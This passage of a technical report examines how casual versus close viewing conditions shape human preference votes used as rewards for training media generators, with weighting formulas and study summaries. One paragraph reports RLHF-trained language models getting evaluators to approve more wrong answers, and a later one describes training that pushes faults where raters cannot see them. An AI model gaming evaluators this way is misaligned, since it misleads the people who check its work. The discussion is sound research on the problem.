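HYPE comes closest in its design, because Zhou and colleagues gave the timed and untimed tests to separate groups. They also compared large StyleGAN face images sampled with and without a setting that avoids unusual faces. In the timed test, people needed 363 milliseconds to tell the faces from real ones with the setting and 241 without it. People in the untimed test misjudged 27.6 per cent of pictures with the setting and 19.0 per cent without it, so the setting made the faces harder to tell from real ones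 in both tests.

This is some evidence that a brief view needn't change which generator does better. But the raters were trying to spot fakes, and all of them had already correctly classified at least 65 per cent of real and fake pictures in an untimed test, practice that ordinary people scrolling through a feed haven't had. The two tests also produce scores in different units, milliseconds and error rates, so we can't calculate whether one version's lead shrank.

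The best evidence on reward training comes from text. Wen and colleagues compared language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learnt from people's ratings or designed to imitate them. They gave people three minutes to check an answer about a long passage or ten minutes to check a computer program, and didn't tell them which version had produced it. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had supplied the correct answers to the passage questions.

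After training, people approved 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points more of the answers and 14.3 points more of the programs, but the share that was correct barely changed. With a reward model trained on votes from a public chatbot arena, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent. This resembles a win rate that rises under casual viewing but not under scrutiny. The parallel is imperfect because the untimed group established which answers were right and did not rate the models' output, and because a question about a passage has a correct answer, unlike a preference between two pictures.

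In *Exploring the Potential of Generative AI for the World Wide Web*, AlDahoul, Hong and colleagues (2023) replaced 409 images on 60 web pages with ones from Stable Diffusion. About 940 people rated either the generated images on their own or the complete pages, on a scale from poor to excellent. Between 70 and 95 per cent of the single images scored "fair" or higher, while 95 per cent of the pages scored "good" or higher. The pages may have scored better because each image was smaller and less prominent, but their raters were also judging text and layout that were not generated.

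## Choosing the condition a reward should represent

In the invented study of casual and scrutinising votes, people chose the reward-trained generator over its starting model 62 per cent of the time in the casual condition and 44 per cent in the scrutinising one. A reward model fitted to the casual votes would therefore score the trained generator higher, while one fitted to the scrutinising votes would score the starting model higher. Collecting more votes would make both figures more precise, but the choice between them depends on what people will do with the output. The ITU (2019) likewise bases the choice of listening test on the purpose of the assessment.

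### Four possible targets

One option is to collect votes in the setting where most people will see or hear the output. Staelens, Van den Broeck and colleagues argue for this in video testing in *Lessons Learned during Real-life QoE Assessment*. They gave people full-length films on DVD, with faults added, to watch at home. The viewers didn't know about the faults and had to keep their questionnaire sealed until the film was over. They reported frozen frames significantly less often than viewers in a laboratory did. Some may have noticed a freeze and forgotten it by the end, but people absorbed in a story probably miss faults that they would catch in a ten-second test clip. If removing faults that viewers miss makes a generator's output less appealing, the audience gets a less appealing result and sees no benefit.

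The case for having raters examine outputs closely is that a short test has to represent a long period of use. The ITU designed the demanding procedure in BS.1116, its standard for small audio faults, to reveal problems that may emerge during extensive exposure in real life. It also warns that the results are not primarily meant for extrapolation to the general public. A further argument, from this report's own analysis, is that people enlarge, crop, edit and keep what they generate. They can easily shrink a clean picture for a phone, but changing the display won't repair fused fingers. However, a picture preferred on a monitor may look dull in a feed, so votes from close examination can't simply replace casual ones.

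A developer who knows how people use the output can weight several conditions accordingly. Chen, Kokaram and colleagues (2017), in *Encoding Bitrate Optimization Using Playback Statistics for HTTP-based Adaptive Video Streaming*, did this for Google's video platform, where the player switches between versions of a video to suit the screen and the connection. They defined average quality as

Q = λ₁q₁ + λ₂q₂ + …

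where q is the quality of each version and λ is its share of viewing time. They estimated the shares from a million playback records, then cut the amount of data sent while keeping Q above a lower limit. Their quality figures came from a formula that compares each version with the original video, so this is a precedent for the weighting and not evidence about preferences.

The last option is to score appeal and absence of faults separately and set a minimum score for absence of faults. Pinterest does something similar when it publishes generated advertisements. Wang and colleagues measure appeal by clicks in the feed, but count an image as defective if either of two trained reviewers flags a fault.

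*Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) gives a formula for building a minimum into a reward, although its minimum applies to how well the picture matches the prompt:

R = exp(Δa) × c if c is above φ, and 0 otherwise

Here c is the match with the prompt, φ is the minimum match, and Δa is the gain in aesthetic score over a reference picture. A gain of 2 points multiplies the reward by 7.4, but a picture whose match is below the minimum gets no reward. A limit on faults could work the same way. In a weighted sum, by contrast, enough appeal can make up for any fault.

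A fault score can't be the whole reward. *From Handcrafted to Generative* (2026), on icons for Amazon's Alexa+, points out that a generator trained only to minimise defects could draw two clean strokes of the wrong object and score perfectly. Even when a system uses several rewards, one of them can mix appeal with faults. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes separate rewards for prompt match, aesthetics and portraits, but the portrait reward covers both facial attractiveness and realistic skin and hair. An attractive face could therefore offset unnatural skin in that score.

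### The weight that decides the winner

If casual use has weight w and scrutinising use has the rest, the trained generator's weighted win rate in per cent is

62w + 44(1 − w) = 44 + 18w

This equals 50 when w is 6/18, or one third. The trained generator wins if the casual weight is higher than that, and the starting model wins if it is lower.

| Weight of casual use | Weighted win rate of trained generator | Winner |
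|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60.2% | Trained generator |
| 50% | 53.0% | Trained generator |
| 33.3% | 50.0% | Tie |
| 20% | 47.6% | Starting model |

The tie point is uncertain because the win rates are uncertain. The tie would fall at a casual weight of 25 per cent if the true scrutinising win rate were 46 per cent, and at a casual weight of 40 per cent if it were 42 per cent. A developer who estimates casual use at between 25 and 40 per cent therefore has no clear winner.

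The result also depends on whether the developer measures use by viewings or by viewing time. Suppose that people see a set of pictures 900 times in a feed, for 2 seconds each, and 100 times at full size, for 40 seconds each. Casual use makes up 90 per cent of the viewings but only 31 per cent of the viewing time. The trained generator wins with 60.2 per cent if the developer counts viewings, but loses with 49.6 per cent if the developer counts seconds, as Google's researchers did. Developers can get either figure from usage records, but can't tell from those records which one a reward should follow.

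Developers who pool votes without choosing weights give each viewing condition a weight equal to its share of the votes. With 5,000 votes from phones and 500 from monitors, casual viewing gets 91 per cent of the weight, regardless of how people use the pictures. Published composite scores also depend on the choice of weights. Hong and colleagues report an overall score that weights prompt consistency at 0.7, realism at 0.2 and aesthetics at 0.1. Their artefact reward raised realism by 0.13 and lowered aesthetics by 0.06, which added 0.020 to the overall score. Swapping the weights for realism and aesthetics would reduce that gain to 0.001.

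A developer who has kept several checkpoints has more than two generators to choose from. For the checkpoints in the earlier invented training run, the same calculation gives these weighted win rates against the starting model:

- step 80: 57 + 2w
- step 160: 51 + 11w
- step 240: 44 + 18w

Step 80 is best if casual use has a weight below two thirds, and step 160 is best above that. Step 240 never beats step 160 and equals it only if all use is casual, so people can agree to reject step 240 even if they disagree about the weights.

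### Rare uses with high costs

A win rate counts how many people prefer an output and ignores how much it matters to them. Suppose that 95 per cent of a generator's pictures go into feeds, where each is worth one unit more to its user than the starting model's picture. The other 5 per cent go onto posters, where garbled lettering forces a reprint that costs 40 units. If everyone votes accordingly, the trained generator wins 95 per cent of the votes, but its average benefit is

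0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 40 = −1.05

so people would be better off with the starting model. The two would tie if a reprint cost 19 units.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses this problem for reward models in general. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a vote but doesn't reach the reward model. In its example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The few who need the grant lose a great deal if the chatbot stops mentioning it, but their votes count no more than anyone else's.

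Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary training on pooled comparisons ranks options by Borda count, the average share of votes that each option would win against the others. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average benefit, which no method can always recover from comparisons alone, even with unlimited votes. A developer who wants the reward to reflect the cost of faults therefore has to measure that cost separately, for example by asking print customers what they would pay to avoid a fault. The paper doesn't discuss picture size or viewing time, but both fit its definition of hidden context when the reward model receives only the picture and the prompt.

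Their partial remedy is a model that predicts a range of scores for each output. Developers can then rank outputs by the low end of the range, which penalises those that some voters may strongly dislike. They tested this on text, with a mix of votes on helpfulness and votes on harmlessness. With average scores, one version of the model ranked the harmful answer higher for 32.1 per cent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Ranking by the low end cut this to 13.4 per cent and left accuracy on helpfulness unchanged.

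The method might give lower scores to images that casual raters like and careful raters reject, though nobody appears to have tried this. If the data include the presentation condition, it is simpler to train one reward model for each condition. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so a few demanding print customers shouldn't automatically decide what everyone else gets.

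### Five uses compared

The table shows how the four options apply to different uses. The judgements in it are this report's own analysis, since no published study appears to have compared the options on generated media.

| Use | Match ordinary use | Scrutinise | Weight by use | Appeal with a minimum for faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed advertisement | Measures appeal but can miss an altered product | Gives too much weight to harmless faults | Nearly the same as matching use | Best fit |
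| Print | Works if raters see the print size | Works if magnification is high enough | Useful if the picture also appears online | Helps to avoid reprints |
| Film shot | Represents the audience but not the editor | Represents the editor but not the audience | Difficult, because few editors decide for many viewers | Best fit |
| Audiobook | Works only with long passages | Can stand in for hours of listening | Useful for a mix of cars, speakers and headphones | Useful if the minimum covers late faults |
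| General-purpose generator | No single use to match | Protects demanding users but may cost appeal | Weights unknown | Best fit, though the minimum is hard to set |

In a feed advertisement, an altered picture of the product could mislead a buyer, even if few people notice the change while scrolling. Pinterest users see pictures with generated backgrounds about 75 million times a day, so a fault in one view out of 10,000 would appear 7,500 times a day. Clicks are also an incomplete measure of appeal. In the test by Wang and colleagues, generated backgrounds raised the click-through rate by 18.0 per cent over plain white ones, but raised the rate of clicks followed by at least 30 seconds of attention by only 7.6 per cent, so much of the extra interest was apparently brief.

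Ordinary viewing of a print can be more demanding than scrutiny on a monitor. A picture 1,024 pixels wide, printed 30 centimetres wide and viewed from 40 centimetres, has about 24 pixels per degree. The same picture has 52 on the monitor in the earlier example and 168 as a small picture in a phone feed. A grid that repeats every four pixels has 6 cycles per degree on the print, close to the range where the eye is most sensitive. Raters at the monitor would need to see the picture at a little over twice its one-to-one size to match this print.

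A film audience sees a shot once, in motion and as part of a story, while the editor may pause it, crop it or change its colours. A fault can matter even if viewers rarely notice it. In the home-viewing experiment, people noticed fewer freezes at home, but most said they would not tolerate them because a freeze breaks the flow of the film. Researchers studying film shots should therefore ask viewers both what they noticed and how much it bothered them.

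An audiobook doesn't fit neatly into either the casual or the scrutinising condition, because people may listen while cooking but still play the whole book. If a listener has a 5 per cent chance of noticing a metallic voice in any given hour, the chance of noticing it at least once in ten hours is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

assuming that the hours are independent. A ten-minute test on the same equipment would nearly always miss it. Close listening to shorter passages is a practical substitute, provided that some come from late in the book.

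The developer of a general-purpose generator may not know the weights at all. One approach is to limit the largest possible loss. In the training run above, a developer who chooses step 80 loses at most 3 points of win rate, if all use is casual. One who chooses step 160 loses up to 6 points, if all use is scrutinising. Step 80 is therefore safer for a developer with no information about use.

Developers can also train a separate variant for each use, as Pinterest does because its tasks have conflicting requirements. A variant specialised in backgrounds produced pictures without defects 58.4 per cent of the time, compared with 54.2 per cent for the general model. With 637 pictures, the margin of error on that difference is about 5 points if the two samples are independent, so this is weak evidence for specialisation. Wang and colleagues themselves recommend large general models for open-ended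 generation.

### Laboratory control and ordinary variety

After choosing a use to represent, a researcher must also decide how tightly to control the setting. Hosu and colleagues argue that laboratories measure atypical conditions, and that reliable group judgements from varied conditions generalise better, but they didn't test this by comparing judgements from the two kinds of setting. Laboratory standards put more weight on repeatability, so that different teams can exchange and compare results.

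The experiment by Pinson and colleagues supports the case for variety. Six laboratories in four countries showed people the same 60 video clips in ten settings, including a cafeteria and a patio. Average scores from any two settings correlated at between 0.93 and 0.99. Tests in public places needed 35 people to match the sensitivity of 24 in a laboratory, so the main drawback of an uncontrolled setting was extra noise in the scores, which more raters could average out.

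That finding may not hold for two strong generators. The clips ranged from very bad to nearly excellent, and the correlations fell when the researchers looked at a narrower range. Everyone was also told to rate quality, which, as Staelens and colleagues point out, kept people focused on it even in public places. This may explain why a cafeteria barely changed the scores, while watching a whole film at home changed what people noticed.

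Researchers often judge online tests by how well they agree with laboratory tests. In *A crowdsourcing approach to video quality assessment* (2022), scores from people who passed a viewing-distance check agreed significantly better with laboratory scores than those from people who failed it. The check is therefore worth using if the laboratory represents the intended use. But *Impact of the Number of Votes on the Reliability and Validity* (2020) notes that controlled listening no longer reflects normal use of a speech service, even though laboratory results often serve as the gold standard. If a reward is meant to represent phone users, their scores may be correct even when they differ from laboratory scores.

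Laboratory control is better for detecting a small fault, finding its cause, or comparing results from different years. Ordinary, varied conditions are better for predicting how a particular population will vote, provided that the raters' equipment and habits resemble that population's. The ten freelancers who rated pictures for Hosu and colleagues covered only a few of the conditions in which people view images. Averaging ratings can't remove an error that all raters share, such as missing a grid that isn't visible on any phone in the study.

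Many studies can allow varied conditions and still check or record them. *Scaling Audio-Visual Quality Assessment Dataset via Crowdsourcing* (2026) accepts a mixture of devices but adds basic environment checks, simple training and rater screening. In *A New Subjective Audiovisual & Video Quality Testing Recommendation*, Pinson and Janowski (2014) explain that the ITU's former P.913 standard allowed flexible environments but required studies to report them. For a reward, the most useful details to report are the device and picture size for each vote, because developers can then reweight the votes later without collecting new ones.

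### Faults that nobody notices

In the second experiment by Staelens and colleagues, professional interpreters translating a video generally didn't notice that the sound was late until the delay reached 240 milliseconds. People whose only task was to look for such delays noticed them much more often. Correcting a shorter delay might make no difference to the interpreters' work, which makes it appealing to say that a fault nobody notices in use is not a fault. No author appears to defend this view outright, but a definition of quality that Staelens and colleagues cite comes close. It equates quality with how acceptable a service is "as perceived subjectively by the end-user".

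However, "nobody noticed" often means that nobody in a small test noticed. If one person in 100 would see a fault, there is an 82 per cent chance that nobody in a test of 20 people will see it. Long exposure gives people more chances to notice a fault, as in the audiobook example.

People may also keep the output after its first use. Hosu and colleagues point out that printing a picture too large can make flaws in the source image more noticeable. A better screen can have a similar effect. In the earlier phone example, a screen with 460 pixels per inch could barely show a four-pixel grid that a screen with 400 could not. People who keep a picture for years may therefore discover a fault they could not see when they made it. This point about future screens is this report's own analysis, and it matters little for a picture that people see once and delete.

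In reward training, faults can grow in response to the votes, which doesn't happen with ordinary photographs. Lang and colleagues show in theory that training on the judgements of people with a partial view favours whatever looks good from that view. Suppose that people using a monitor notice a grid at 1 per cent contrast, while people looking at a feed notice it only at 6 per cent. Votes from the feed won't discourage the grid below 6 per cent, so if strengthening it improves something feed users can see, training may push it towards that level. A fault could similarly move to the edge of the picture, where raters seldom look. These examples are inferences, and no study described here has observed them in an image generator.

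Not every fault that magnification reveals is worth removing, so a reasonable minimum is to check for faults under the viewing conditions of the most demanding use that the developer intends to support. If that use is the 30-centimetre print, raters should check for faults at about 24 pixels per degree, even if the votes on visual appeal come from phones.
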